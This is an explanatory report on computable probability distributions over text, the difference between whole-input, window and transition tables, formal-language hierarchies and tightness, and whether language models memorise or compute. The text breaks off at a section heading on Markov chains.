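# Computable distributions over text, lookup tables, and whether language models memorise or compute

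## What next-token distributions, computability and lookup tables are

A language model assigns probabilities to text. Given the words so far, it gives a probability for each possible next word. In an example from Aalto University's *Towards Language Models*, the words "The cat sat on the" are followed by "mat" or "chair" with high probability and by "telescope" with very low probability. The idea is older than the electronic computer. Andrey Markov studied how letters in a text depend on the letters before them in the early 1900s, and Claude Shannon generated imitation English from such statistics in 1948. The chat systems of the 2020s also rely on next-word probabilities, which they calculate using neural networks with billions of adjustable numbers.

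Some people think a language model is only a very large lookup table, which stores patterns of text and gives them back. Others think it carries out procedures, much as a calculator does, and can therefore handle inputs that nobody stored. The dispute is partly mathematical (what can a finite table hold, and what can a language model's network compute?) and partly empirical (what do trained models actually do?). Both parts depend on a few words, especially "table", that people use in different senses.

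### Strings and next-token distributions

Language models work on tokens. A token is one symbol of a fixed, finite vocabulary, usually a word or part of a word. In *Large Language Models*, Baptista, Stuart and Tran (2026) explain byte-pair encoding, the usual way to build the vocabulary, with a small example. It starts with the letters a, b and c and the text abcababc. The most common neighbouring pair is ab, and replacing it with a new symbol, d, gives dcddc. The most common pair is now dc, and replacing it with e gives ede. The same procedure, run on large bodies of internet text, turns most common words into single tokens.

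Mathematicians call the vocabulary an alphabet and a finite sequence of its symbols a string. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023), a set of course notes, defines a language model as a probability distribution over all finite strings, so the probabilities of all the strings add up to 1. There are infinitely many strings, so nobody can list every probability. In practice, modellers use a next-token distribution, a rule that takes a prefix (the text so far, which may be empty) and gives a probability for every token and for stopping.

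A vocabulary of two tokens, a and b, is enough to show how this works. Let stopping have probability 1/2 at every point. Divide the other half between a and b in proportion to how often each has occurred so far, plus one. For some short prefixes the rule gives these values:

| Prefix | Next token a | Next token b | Stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| a | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| ab | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
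| aab | 3/10 | 1/5 | 1/2 |

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of a whole string is the product of these next-token probabilities and the probability of stopping after the last token. The string ab has probability 1/4 × 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/48. The string aa is twice as likely, with probability 1/4 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1/24, because the rule gives more probability to tokens that have already occurred. In the course notes' example with words, "The" opens a text with probability 0.04, "best" follows it with probability 0.13, and the text then ends with probability 0.22, so the complete text "The best" has probability 0.001144.

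Conversely, every distribution over finite strings yields a next-token distribution. In this example, the strings that begin with a have a total probability of 1/4, and those that begin with ab have a total probability of 1/24. The probability of b after a is the second total divided by the first, which is 1/6.

The reverse does not quite hold, because a next-token rule can put probability on endless text. Suppose that the probability of stopping is 1/4 at the first step, 1/9 at the second, 1/16 at the third and so on. Then half of all runs never stop, and the probabilities of the finite strings add up to only 1/2. The course notes call a model "tight" when it puts no probability on endless text. *Probability Distributions Computed by Autoregressive Transformers* (Yang, Svete and colleagues, 2025) makes tightness part of its definition. The two-token rule above is tight, since the chance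 of still running after n steps is 1 in 2^n.

### What "computable" means

A function is computable if a single finite program gives the correct output for every input, however long. A different program for each input is not enough, because for any one input some program just prints the right answer. The single program may use any amount of time and memory, as long as it finishes.

Alan Turing gave the standard account of a program in 1936. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape of cells with one symbol in each, a head that reads one cell at a time, and a finite number of internal states. At each step, the current state and the symbol under the head determine which symbol the machine writes, which way the head moves and which state comes next. A finite list of these rules defines the machine. The tape holds the input at the start and the output when the machine halts. *Towards common-sense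 reasoning via conditional simulation* (Freer, Roy and Tenenbaum, 2012) describes a version with several tapes, which can compute the same functions. Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can take a description of any other Turing machine and an input, and produce the output that machine would produce. An ordinary laptop would be universal if its memory had no limit.

Many probabilities have infinitely many digits, which complicates the definition of a computable distribution. Language models usually end with a step called softmax, which takes a score for each token, raises the number e (about 2.718) to the power of each score, and divides each result by their sum. With two tokens whose scores are 0 and 1, the token with score 0 gets the probability 1/(1 + e) = 0.268941..., and no fraction equals that number. A program can still approximate it as closely as anyone likes. A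 distribution is therefore called computable if a single program can take any prefix, any token (or the stop signal) and any whole number k, and return a fraction within 2^-k of the true probability. In this example, 27/100 is close enough for k = 8, since it is off by about a thousandth and the tolerance is 1/256. For k = 20 the tolerance is smaller, and 268,941/1,000,000 is close enough.

Freer and colleagues similarly define a computable distribution over whole strings, with a single program for all strings, and *Algorithmic Statistics* uses a machine that takes an input and a tolerance and halts with a fraction. For tight models, the whole-string and next-token definitions are equivalent if every prefix has probability above zero. A program can compute a string's probability by multiplying next-token probabilities. To go the other way, it needs the total probability of the infinitely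 many strings that share a prefix, which it can approximate in finite time. It goes through all strings one by one and keeps two running totals of their probabilities, one for the strings that begin with the prefix and one for the rest. The first total is a lower bound on the sum, and 1 minus the second is an upper bound. The bounds converge, and the program stops when they are close enough.

Not every next-token distribution is computable. Suppose all programs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, and the only options after each prefix are the tokens *a* and *b* and stopping. After a prefix of length n, *a* has probability 3/8 if program n eventually halts and 1/8 if it runs forever. Stopping always has probability 1/2, and *b* has the remainder. These probabilities are all well defined, but a program that computed them to within 1/16 could be used to determine whether any given program halts,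 which Turing proved no program can do.

Actual language models are far from this border. *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (2024) describes them as a function applied to the prefix, followed by softmax, and notes that all standard designs can run in time polynomial in the length of the prefix. Mazor, Morgan and Pass (2026) build the same speed requirement into their formal model in *Language Modeling is Monotone Compression*. *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models* (2026) goes further and assumes that every next-token probability is an exact fraction, which suits real hardware because it works with a fixed number of digits. Some mathematical accounts don't use the notion of computability at all. For example, *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (2022) leaves it to future work. It is therefore common ground that a language model defines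 a computable distribution, but this means only that some program gives the probabilities, whether by looking them up or by working them out.

### Three things called a table

The word "table" covers three different objects, and the addition of whole numbers shows how far apart they are.

A whole-input table is a finite list that pairs each complete input with its output. A table for adding two 10-digit numbers (leading zeros allowed) needs 10^20 rows, because there are 10^10 choices for each number. A program that uses the table finds the row for its input and reads off the answer. *Representation in large language models* (2025), a paper on whether language models have inner representations of the things they write about, describes such an output as "retrieved, rather than generated". The addition table has no row for an 11-digit number, just as the paper's example of a multiplication table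 that ends at 12 × 12 has no entry for 13 × 12.

A transition table is a finite list of single steps, applied again and again. The school method of addition is one. Each row pairs two digits and an incoming carry with a digit to write and an outgoing carry. There are ten possibilities for each digit and two for the carry, which makes 10 × 10 × 2 = 200 rows. To add 478 and 256, start at the right with carry 0 and use one row per column:

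| Column | Digits | Carry in | Write | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ones | 8, 6 | 0 | 4 | 1 |
| Tens | 7, 5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Hundreds | 4, 2 | 1 | 7 | 0 |

The answer is 734. The same 200 rows are enough to add numbers with ten digits or ten million digits, but something else has to move from column to column and keep track of the carry.

Yang and colleagues give the standard formal version, a deterministic finite automaton, which consists of an alphabet, a finite set of states, a starting state, and a function that takes a state and a symbol to the next state. For adding two numbers, the states are "carry 0" and "carry 1", and each symbol is a pair of digits. If each state also has probabilities for the next symbol and for stopping, the automaton defines a next-token distribution. A Turing machine also runs from a transition table, but its tape lets it do more. For instance, it can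 multiply numbers of any length, which a finite automaton can't do because the amount it would have to store grows with the length of the numbers.

A window table falls between these two. It pairs the last k tokens with an output, regardless of what came before them. Aalto University made a small one from the first 50,000 characters of *Romeo and Juliet*, with letters as tokens and k = 1. After "a", the next letter is "t" with probability 0.115, and the probability of a second "a" is zero to four decimal places. Shannon used the two preceding letters in one of his experiments and got text that begins "IN NO IST LAT WHEY CRATICT FROURE". Specialists call these tables n-gram models, where n is k + 1. *Learning Deterministic Weighted Automata with Queries and Counterexamples* (2019) describes n-grams as "merely tables of observed samples" and reports that they were strong competitors for languages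 with mostly local patterns. Their drawback is size, since the number of rows grows exponentially with k.

A window table can slide along a text of any length, so unlike a whole-input table, it always has an answer. But that answer can't depend on anything outside the window. Suppose a window table for addition covers the current column and the two columns to its right, which takes 100^3, or one million, rows. That is nearly always enough. A column's two digits determine the carry it sends on, unless they add up to exactly 9, in which case it passes on whatever carry it received. With random digits this happens in one column out of ten, so the two columns to the right both add up to 9 one time in a hundred, and in half of those cases there is a carry to pass on. A table that always uses the no-carry answer in these cases will therefore get about one digit in 200 wrong. Each further column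 in the window makes the errors ten times rarer and the table a hundred times longer. Some errors always remain, because adding 1 to a row of nines sends a carry across the whole row, however long it is.

So a million rows of one kind of table do worse than 200 rows of another, and much confusion in the debate comes from mixing up the kinds. Only whole-input tables are limited to giving back stored answers, so the fact that every digital computer runs from a finite transition table does not show that computers have the same limit. Nor must a fluent model follow general procedures just because no machine could hold a whole-input table for English conversation, since that fact does not rule out the model using a good window table.

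### What a transformer does

Nearly all current large language models are transformers, a type of neural network. A transformer turns a prefix into a next-token distribution in one pass through a fixed number of layers. It first replaces each token with a list of numbers, called a vector. Within each layer, an operation called attention compares the vector at each position with the vectors at earlier positions and mixes in information from them, giving more weight to better matches. A small network then transforms the vector at each position separately. After the last layer, the model computes a score for each token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

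All this depends on the model's weights, which are numbers that are set during training and stay fixed while the model produces text. Baptista and colleagues explain that the model uses the same weights for prefixes of every length, because a separate set for each length would need too much data and storage. A prefix still can't be longer than the context window, the largest number of tokens the model can take in at once, which is 4,096 for Meta's LLaMA-2 and up to 128,000 for some later LLaMA models.

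In autoregressive decoding, the system writes a text by picking a token according to the probabilities, adding it to the input and running the model again, until the model produces the stop signal. *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal* (2024) raises the question of how to continue once the text is longer than the context window. One simple policy is to drop the oldest tokens. The next-token distribution then depends only on the last N tokens, where N is the size of the context window, and a window table with k = N would give the same probabilities. The view that a language model is a finite table starts from this fact.

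Decoding also lets a model store intermediate results in a chain of thought, which is text that it writes before its answer and can then read. In the earlier example, 478 + 256, a model that answers at once and writes the sum from left to right has to produce the 7 first, although that digit depends on carries from the right. If the model first writes out the columns from the right, with each carry, then each step needs only two digits and a carry that is already in the text. The text then serves as a Turing machine's tape, and the repeated runs of the model supply the loop that a transition table needs. Baptista and colleagues report that prompting for a chain of thought has produced more factual answers in some settings.

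### Memorising, computing, and what outputs can show

Suppose one machine adds 10-digit numbers by looking up answers in a table of 10^20 rows, and another uses the school method. They give the same answer to every question, so they have the same extension, which is the complete set of input-output pairs. They differ in procedure, the steps that lead from input to output. *Representation in large language models* makes the general point that a lookup table could implement any finite function that a system computes in a cleverer way. So a record of correct answers, however long, does not by itself settle which procedure produced them. To find out, one has to ask whether a table that size could fit in the machine, test the machine on 11-digit numbers, or examine its internal workings.

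In this report, to memorise is to produce an output because that case, or one very like it, was stored during training. To compute, as the opposite of memorising, is to reach the output by steps that would also work on cases that were not stored. This is narrower than Turing's sense, in which looking up a row in a table is also a computation. To generalise is to give correct outputs for inputs that were not in the training data, which an observer can measure from outside. Generalisation is evidence of computing, but only limited evidence. The three-column window table, for example, would correctly add a great many pairs of numbers that it had not been given, even though it never carries a digit further than two columns.

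Memorising and computing can also work together. Children learn the sums of single digits by heart and compute everything longer. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Tian and colleagues, 2026), from the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, similarly combines the two in a language model by adding window tables to a transformer in a module called Engram. Engram uses the last few tokens to look up rows, each of which holds a vector, and a gate that depends on the wider context sets how strongly the vector counts. A row for every possible combination of tokens would take too much room, so unrelated combinations sometimes share one. When the DeepSeek team divided a fixed budget of parameters between tables and network, the best results came from giving the tables 20 to 25 percent of the parameters that are inactive for any given token. At about 60 percent, the model did no better than one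 without tables. The team interprets this as showing that memory cannot replace computation where a task depends on the wider context.

The tables in a later DeepSeek model, V4.1-Flash, take up 203 gigabytes, 40 percent of the stored model. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set them to zero and tested the model on PopQA, a set of questions about little-known people and things. The score fell by 36.8 points from about 52. The answers were still well formed, but the facts in them were wrong. Compressing the tables to about one bit per number lowers the score by only 3.87 points, but it can still spoil single facts. When asked who wrote *The Pianoplayers*, the intact model correctly names Anthony Burgess, while the model with compressed tables names Ellen Gilchrist. These results are good evidence about where this model keeps its rare facts, but weaker evidence about transformers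 in general, because this network had the tables throughout training and so had less need to store such facts in its own weights.

An ordinary transformer has no separate lookup table that could be removed. Cheng and colleagues say that it has to "simulate retrieval through computation", and that it uses several early layers just to recognise a name that spans more than one token. If they are right, even a fact the model has plainly memorised reaches the output through many steps of arithmetic, so an observer cannot tell from the arithmetic alone whether the model memorised the answer or computed it.

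## Why some computable distributions fit in no finite table

A whole-input table covers inputs only up to some maximum length, which was ten digits for the addition table, but a next-token distribution needs values for prefixes of every length. Adding a final row for "anything else" would help only if the next-token probabilities were the same after all but finitely many prefixes. A whole-input table therefore can't represent a rule such as parity, whose answers keep changing however long the text gets. People on different sides of the debate about language models agree on this limit and on the corresponding limits of window tables and transition tables, most of which have short proofs.

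### Parity

Suppose the tokens are *a* and *b*, and text stops with probability 0.05 at every point. The next token is *a* with probability 0.9 if the prefix has an even number of *b*'s, and with probability 0.1 if it has an odd number. The remaining probability goes to *b*.

No window table gives these values. For a window of k tokens, compare the prefix a^k, which is k *a*'s in a row, with b a^k, which adds one *b* in front. Both end in the same k tokens, so the table assigns the same probability of *a* after each. The correct probabilities are 0.9 and 0.1, so the table's value is off by at least 0.4 for one of them. This holds for every k, so a longer window does not help.

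A transition table with two states is enough:

| State | *a* | *b* | Stop | State after *a* | State after *b* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.05 | Even | Odd |
| Odd | 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.05 | Odd | Even |

The table starts in the state "even". For the prefix *bab*, it moves to "odd" on the first *b*, stays there on the *a*, and returns to "even" on the second *b*, so the next token is *a* with probability 0.9. Parity is a standard test for transformers. Yang and colleagues note that one simplified type of transformer, in which attention picks out a single position, cannot express it.

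The proof covers all prefixes, including very unlikely ones. In text that the rule produces, an odd number of *b*'s is followed by ten *a*'s only once in ten billion cases (0.1^10). A table with a ten-token window could treat ten *a*'s as a sign of an even count and almost never be wrong. So the result rules out a window table that is right after every prefix, but a window table could still be right for most of the text anyone would see.

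### Matching counts

Some rules can't be written as a finite transition table either. One such rule is to flip a coin until it comes up tails, then write n *a*'s followed by n *b*'s, where n is the number of flips. The string ab has probability 1/2, aabb has 1/4 and aaabbb has 1/8. As a next-token rule, the first token is always *a*. After k *a*'s, the next token is *a* or *b* with probability 1/2 each. After the first *b*, every token is *b* until the counts match, and then the text stops.

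A transition table with 100 states cannot always match the number of *b*'s to the number of *a*'s. There are more prefixes in the list a, aa, aaa and so on, up to a^101, than there are states, so two of them, a^i and a^j with i smaller than j, must lead to the same state. Adding i *b*'s to both leads to the same state again, so the table gives the same next-token probabilities after a^i b^i and a^j b^i. But a^i b^i is complete and has to stop, while a^j b^i needs another *b*, so the table is wrong about at least one of them. The same argument works for any finite number of states.

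This reasoning goes back to John Myhill and Anil Nerode, who published it in the late 1950s. Two prefixes are distinguishable if some continuation, possibly empty, leads to different next-token distributions. A distribution has a transition table exactly when its prefixes can be sorted into finitely many groups, with no two prefixes in the same group distinguishable. The smallest table has one state per group. Parity has two groups. For matching counts, every a^k is in a group of its own, even though the next token has the same probabilities after a, aa and aaa, because the difference between a^i and a^j, with i < j, appears only i tokens later. The result also covers window tables, because a window table is a transition table whose state is the last k tokens.

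A short program with one counter handles matching counts by adding 1 for each *a*, subtracting 1 for each *b*, and stopping the text when the counter returns to zero. The program is the same for every n, and only the number in the counter grows, from 7 bits for n = 100 to 20 bits for n = 1,000,000. A real computer has a largest number it can store, so strictly speaking it is a finite-state machine and will fail at some very large n. With more memory, the same program would handle larger n, whereas extending a transition table means filling in new rows.

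The Myhill-Nerode argument has one gap, which is that it assumes the prefix determines the state. Yang and colleagues show that an automaton with random transitions can produce distributions that no deterministic one can. For example, suppose a single hidden coin flip sets the probability of stopping at each point in a string of *a*'s, with 1/2 for heads and 1/4 for tails. Given only the text so far, the probability of stopping is 0.375 at the start, 0.35 after one *a* and about 0.327 after two. It keeps falling towards 0.25 but never reaches it, so all the prefixes are distinguishable, even though only two hidden states produce the text.

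Hidden states do not help a finite automaton match counts. After each prefix, an automaton with m hidden states could be in some set of those states, and there are at most 2^m such sets. If we ignore the probabilities, these sets can serve as the states of a deterministic table that accepts exactly the complete strings the automaton can generate. To match counts, that table would have to accept a^i b^i and reject a^j b^i, which is impossible by the argument above.

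### A case beyond counters and stacks

A stack is a list of unlimited length in which a program can read and change only the top item. It suits nested brackets because each closing bracket has to match the most recent one still open. A counter is a stack with only one kind of item.

*Calibrating Generative Models* (Icard, 2019) describes a distribution that neither can produce. The string starts as *aa*. Each flip of a fair coin either ends the process (heads) or doubles the number of *a*'s (tails). The strings a^2, a^4, a^8 and a^16 have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. The next-token rule is very simple. If the number of tokens so far is 2, 4, 8 or a higher power of two, the text stops with probability 1/2, and otherwise the next token is *a*.

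Icard produces these strings with a grammar, a list of rules for replacing one piece of text with another. A marker symbol moves through the text from left to right and turns each *a* into *aa*. At the right-hand end, a coin flip determines whether the grammar removes all the markers and stops, or returns to the left and doubles the number of *a*s again.

A short proof shows that finite-state automata cannot do this. Icard shows that when *a* is the only token, an automaton with m states, hidden or not, obeys a fixed recurrence in which the probability of each string is a weighted sum of the probabilities of the m strings just shorter than it. So if m lengths in a row have probability zero, all greater lengths do too. The doubling distribution gives zero to the 15 lengths from 17 to 31 but 1/32 to length 32, which rules out automata with 15 states or fewer. Its later, longer gaps rule out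 larger automata.

A theorem that Rohit Parikh published in 1966 completes the argument for stack programs. It implies that, with a single token, a finite-state automaton can produce any set of strings that a stack program can. No finite-state automaton can produce strings of exactly the lengths 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on, because the gaps between them keep growing, so no stack program can either.

### Icard's hierarchy of distributions

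In the 1950s Noam Chomsky sorted grammars into levels according to the form of their rules. Each level corresponds to a kind of memory, from a finite number of states at the bottom to a Turing machine's tape at the top. Icard studies grammars whose rules have probabilities, so that each grammar defines a distribution over strings instead of only a set of them. He mostly considers texts made by repeating a single token, where a distribution is a list of probabilities for the lengths 0, 1, 2 and so on.

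His main tool is the generating function, which packs the whole list into one expression:

G(z) = P(0) + P(1)z + P(2)z² + P(3)z³ + ...

where P(n) is the probability of length n. If P(n) is 1/2^n for every n from 1 upwards, the sum is z/(2 − z), a ratio of two polynomials. Functions of this form are called rational, and Icard proves that finite-state grammars never give anything else. Grammars with the power of a stack, which Chomsky called context-free, always give algebraic functions, meaning solutions of polynomial equations. The doubling distribution gives a function that is not algebraic. If one multiplies each P(n) by n, the coefficients at 2, 4, 8 and so on all become 1, which leaves z² + z⁴ + z⁸ + ..., and mathematicians have proved that this sum solves no polynomial equation. Multiplying the coefficients in this way would have kept an algebraic function algebraic, so the original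 was not algebraic either.

| Type of grammar | Memory | Generating function | Example of a distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | Finite number of states | Always rational | Length n with probability 1/2^n |
| Context-free | One stack | Always algebraic | Duration of a random walk |
| Indexed | Stacks that the grammar can copy | Can be non-algebraic | Length 2^k with probability 1/2^k |
| Context-sensitive | Tape without erasing | Can be non-algebraic | Length k! with probability 1/2^k |
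| Unrestricted | Unlimited tape | Can be non-algebraic | Any computable distribution |

A finite table can recognise the strings that the random walk in the second row produces, but it cannot give their correct probabilities. A walker starts one step from home and moves one step closer or further away with equal probability. The text has one *a* for each step until the walker gets home. The lengths 1, 3 and 5 have probabilities 1/2, 1/8 and 1/16, where the last is the sum of two routes with probability 1/32 each. The generating function is (1 − √(1 − z²))/z, which is not rational because of the square root. So no finite-state automaton produces this distribution, although one with two states can recognise the possible strings, which are those of odd length.

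Chomsky's levels are nested inside each other (apart from a technicality about the empty string), but Icard's are not. A context-sensitive grammar gives every string a rational probability, while a context-free grammar can give a string an irrational one. In one example, a symbol turns into two copies of itself with probability 1/4, into *a* with probability 1/4, and into nothing with probability 1/2. The probability x of ending with empty text satisfies x = x²/4 + 1/2, so it is 2 − √2, or about 0.586. No context-free grammar produces the Poisson distribution, which statisticians use for the number of random events in a fixed time, and Icard leaves open which higher level is needed to produce it.

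These results all concern exact distributions, and approximation is much easier. Regular grammars can produce any distribution that gives rational probabilities to finitely many strings, and such distributions can approximate any other as closely as one likes. Icard therefore thinks his results lend some support both to those who say a finite brain can only be a finite-state machine and to those who think psychology needs full programming languages. However, the approximation can be very large. In the parity example, strings of fewer than 90 tokens have 99 percent of the probability, but a whole-input table for all prefixes of fewer than 90 tokens would need about 10^27 rows, while the exact transition table has two.

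### Where computability ends

The earlier example, in which the probabilities after n tokens depend on whether program n halts, lies outside the whole hierarchy because no program can tell which programs halt. Turing proved this by contradiction. Suppose a program H could determine whether any given program halts on any given input. Then someone could write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text. D runs forever if the program halts, and halts if it doesn't. Given its own text, D would halt if and only if it did not halt, so H cannot exist. The result also holds for programs without an input, because any input can be written into the program.

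Yet every finite piece of the halting distribution fits in a table. For prefixes of up to 100 tokens, the distribution depends on whether each of 101 programs halts, so there are 2^101 possible tables, one of which is correct. Knowing how many of the programs halt, a number that fits in 7 bits, would be enough to find the correct table. Anyone who knew that number could run all the programs in parallel until that many had halted, and would then know that the rest never will.

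So each length has a correct table and a program that contains it, but no single program works for all lengths. Every distribution, computable or not, has a table for each length (with its probabilities rounded, if necessary), so we can't tell from the existence of these tables whether one program covers all lengths.

Uncomputable distributions are also far more common than computable ones. Programs are finite pieces of text, so one can list them all, along with the distributions they compute. But no list contains all distributions, because one can use any list to define a new distribution that isn't on it. After n tokens, the new distribution gives *a* probability 1/8 if distribution n on the list gives it at least 1/4 after a^n, and 3/8 otherwise. It gives probability 1/2 to stopping and the rest to *b*. The new distribution therefore differs from distribution n by at least 1/8 in the probability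 of *a* after a^n. No program can follow this recipe for the list of all computable distributions, because it would first have to pick out the programs that always finish with valid probabilities, which is as hard as the halting problem.

A weaker requirement than computability avoids this difficulty. A distribution is approximable from below if a program can produce fractions that rise towards each probability, though we may never know how close they are. Icard proves that programs with access to coin flips produce exactly these distributions. The easy half of the proof shows that every such program's distribution is approximable from below. We can estimate the probability that the program prints a given string by trying all sequences of up to i coin flips, adding up the probabilities of those that lead to the string, and increasing i. Some of these programs may run forever without printing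 anything, so the probabilities of the strings may add up to less than 1. If they add up to exactly 1, the distribution is computable, because subtracting the estimates for all other strings from 1 gives an upper bound on a string's probability.

Programs with coin flips are easy to list, because nobody has to check whether they finish. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff used this to define a universal mixture. Number the programs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and let P_i(x) be the probability that the output of program i begins with the text x. The mixture is

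M(x) = P_0(x)/2 + P_1(x)/4 + P_2(x)/8 + ...

Suppose the text comes from program 19, whose weight is 1/2^20. Then M always gives the text at least about a millionth of the probability that program 19 gives it, however long the text gets. This loss is tiny when averaged over a million tokens, so M soon predicts almost as well as program 19. The same holds for every other program on the list.

However, M is not computable. If it were, a program could write a text by always adding whichever of the tokens *a* and *b* is less likely under M. Allowing for rounding, M would give each chosen token a probability of at most 0.6, and so the first n tokens a probability of at most 0.6^n, which shrinks towards zero. But this program is also on the list and writes its text with certainty, so M must always give that text at least the program's fixed weight, which contradicts this bound. Running more programs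 for longer gives lower bounds that approach M. This is not enough for prediction, because a next-token probability is the ratio of two values of M, and lower bounds on both values do not bound their ratio. Language models are computable, so they can at best resemble Solomonoff's mixture.

### From string probabilities to next-token probabilities

Division also causes problems for computable distributions, because a next-token probability is the ratio of two sums of string probabilities. For a tight model, the running totals described earlier give both sums to any accuracy, but a small denominator magnifies errors. Once a program has found a positive lower bound d on the denominator, it can get the ratio to within ε by computing both sums to within εd/2. If the prefix has positive probability, the program will eventually find such a bound. If the prefix has probability zero, the program searches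 forever, and no general method can distinguish this case from one in which the first string with that prefix is very long.

*On the Uncomputability of Partition Functions In Energy-Based Sequence Models* (Lin and McCarthy, 2022) discusses an example of this from *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives* (2020). A string of n symbols has weight 1/3^(n+1) if it consists of a description of a Turing machine and a complete record of that machine running until it halts. All other strings have weight zero. A program can easily check a given record and compute the sum of all weights to any accuracy. But the description of a machine is a prefix with positive probability only if the machine halts. A program that gave every next-token probability as an exact fraction could therefore solve the halting problem, since multiplying the fractions would show whether the prefix has probability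 zero. The 2020 paper is mainly about speed, and argues that standard models do only polynomial-time work per token and so miss distributions whose next token takes longer to compute.

The weights in that example have a computable sum, but this isn't always true. An energy-based model gives each string a weight, and the probability of a string is its weight divided by the sum of all weights, called the partition function or normaliser. Lin and McCarthy show that the weights can be easy to compute even when the normaliser is not. They give each two-symbol string of length n the weight 1/3^(n+1). There are 2^n strings of length n, so the weights add up to 1. Then they choose a Turing machine and add 1 to the weight of any string that is a complete record of that machine running until it halts. There is at most one such string. The normaliser is therefore 2 if the machine halts and 1 if it doesn't,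 so the probability of the empty string is 1/6 or 1/3 respectively.

So no program can find the normaliser for every machine. Lin and McCarthy prove that no randomised procedure that always finishes can, for all models of this type, come within even a fixed factor of the normaliser with probability above 2/3. Adding up the weights of longer and longer strings gives a sum that converges to the right value, but a halting record might still turn up at any length.

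For any one machine, though, the normaliser is either 1 or 2, so a program that prints the right number exists. Lin and McCarthy also consider a single machine that looks for a contradiction in the standard axioms of set theory and halts if it finds one. If the axioms are consistent, the normaliser is 1, but nobody can prove this from the axioms. They call this normaliser uncomputable, which is misleading, because a number can be computable in the usual sense without a proof of its value.

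We can build a single weighting with an uncomputable normaliser by covering all programs at once. We start from the same weights and, for each program n that halts, add 1/4^(n+1) to the weight of the string that records its run. Whether program 0 halts changes the normaliser by 1/4, while all the other programs together can change it by at most 1/12. We could therefore use a good enough approximation of the normaliser to tell whether program 0 halts, a better one to tell whether program 1 halts, and so on for every program. The probability of the empty string is 1/3 divided by this normaliser, so it is also uncomputable, even though a program can quickly compute every weight as an exact fraction.

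The difficulty disappears if the weights never exceed the probabilities that some known, computable and tight next-token model gives to the same strings. Lin and McCarthy prove that the normaliser is then computable. To calculate it to within a thousandth, one finds a length beyond which the model has less than a thousandth of its probability left, and adds up the weights of all strings up to that length. Setting a maximum length for strings also works, though the sum may still take far too long to calculate. A tight next-token model needs no such calculation, because its string probabilities already add up to 1. Lin and McCarthy suggest that this may be why next-token models have become popular and general energy-based models of text have not.

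### Text that never ends

Next-token models have their own normalisation problem if they are not tight, meaning that they put some probability on text that never ends. This can happen even in a window table with k = 1. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* gives an example. At the start or after an *a*, the next token is *a* with probability 0.7 and *b* with probability 0.2, and the text stops with probability 0.1. After a *b*, the next token is always another *b*. The only finite strings with positive probability are the empty string and strings of *a*'s, and their total probability is 0.1/(1 − 0.7) = 1/3. The other 2/3 goes to endless text.

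Keeping only the finite strings and rescaling their probabilities to add up to 1 changes the next-token probabilities. The probability of another *a* stays at 0.7, but stopping now has probability 0.3 and *b* has probability zero. So the original next-token rule does not match any distribution over finite strings. Rescaling can also turn a distribution that programs can approximate from below into one that they cannot. In Icard's example, a program prints *a* with probability p and *aa* with a known probability r, and otherwise runs forever, where p is a number that programs can approximate only from below. Given that the program prints something, the probability of *a* is p/(p + r). If programs could approximate both rescaled probabilities from below, they could compute this ratio, because the two probabilities add up to 1. They could then compute p from the ratio, which contradicts the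 choice of p.

Tightness is easy to check for a transition table with finitely many states. The table is tight exactly when it can stop, immediately or after more tokens, from every state it can reach. A window table built from frequencies in a collection of finished texts is always tight, because every window in it comes from a text that ended.

With unlimited memory, whether a model is tight can depend on how fast its probability of stopping shrinks. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* compares two small neural networks that produce only *a*'s. In one, the probability of stopping after t tokens is 1/(e^t + 1), which gives 0.50, 0.27, 0.12, 0.05 and so on. This is always positive, but finite strings have a total probability of only about 0.702, so the network is not tight. In the other, the probabilities of stopping are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. The chance of still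 running after m steps is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × ... × m/(m + 1) = 1/(m + 1), which shrinks to zero, so this network is tight. In general, a model is tight exactly when its probabilities of stopping at each step, given that the text has not stopped before, have an infinite sum or when stopping is certain at some step.

No program can carry out this test for all models, and Icard points out that the problem is harder than the halting problem. He uses a race to illustrate how a small change in a model can change the result. A tortoise starts one step ahead of a hare and moves one step each round. The hare stays still with probability 3/4 and otherwise jumps between 1 and 7 steps, with each distance equally likely, so it also averages one step per round. The hare eventually catches the tortoise with probability 1, but if the tortoise were even slightly faster, the race would have a positive chance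 of never ending.

*A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* proves that any transformer with a fixed number of layers is tight, meaning that it eventually stops with probability 1. Its internal vectors stay within a bounded region however long the text becomes, so the probability of stopping, computed by softmax, never falls below some fixed positive number. If that number were 0.001, the chance of still running after n steps would be at most 0.999^n. The proof assumes exact arithmetic, and the guarantee can fail in a system that discards unlikely tokens before choosing one, because the stop signal may be among them. With exact arithmetic and no discarded tokens, softmax also gives every token a positive probability, so a transformer meets both conditions under which a program can convert between string probabilities and next-token probabilities.

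## The view that a language model is a finite table

The proofs that some distributions fit in no finite table all rely on prefixes of unlimited length. Actual language models have a context window, so they never receive such prefixes, and the proofs leave open whether an actual model is a finite table after all. The best argument that it is runs as follows:

1. A model has a finite vocabulary.
2. It takes in at most K tokens at once, so it has finitely many possible inputs.
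3. Its weights stay fixed and it does arithmetic at fixed precision, so each input always leads to the same next-token distribution, which is a finite list of numbers with finitely many digits.
4. A finite list can therefore pair every possible input with its distribution.
5. So the model has the same extension as a whole-input table.
6. So the model is a lookup table.

Choosing tokens at random doesn't affect the argument, because the table would list probabilities and the token is drawn afterwards. In practice the last digits of the probabilities can vary from run to run, since graphics chips don't always add numbers in the same order, but an engineer could fix the order. More importantly, the argument covers only the network. A chat system that saves notes to a file and reads them back later has more memory than its context window holds.

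For the network itself, steps 1 to 5 are correct. The dispute is about step 6.

### Language models as Markov chains

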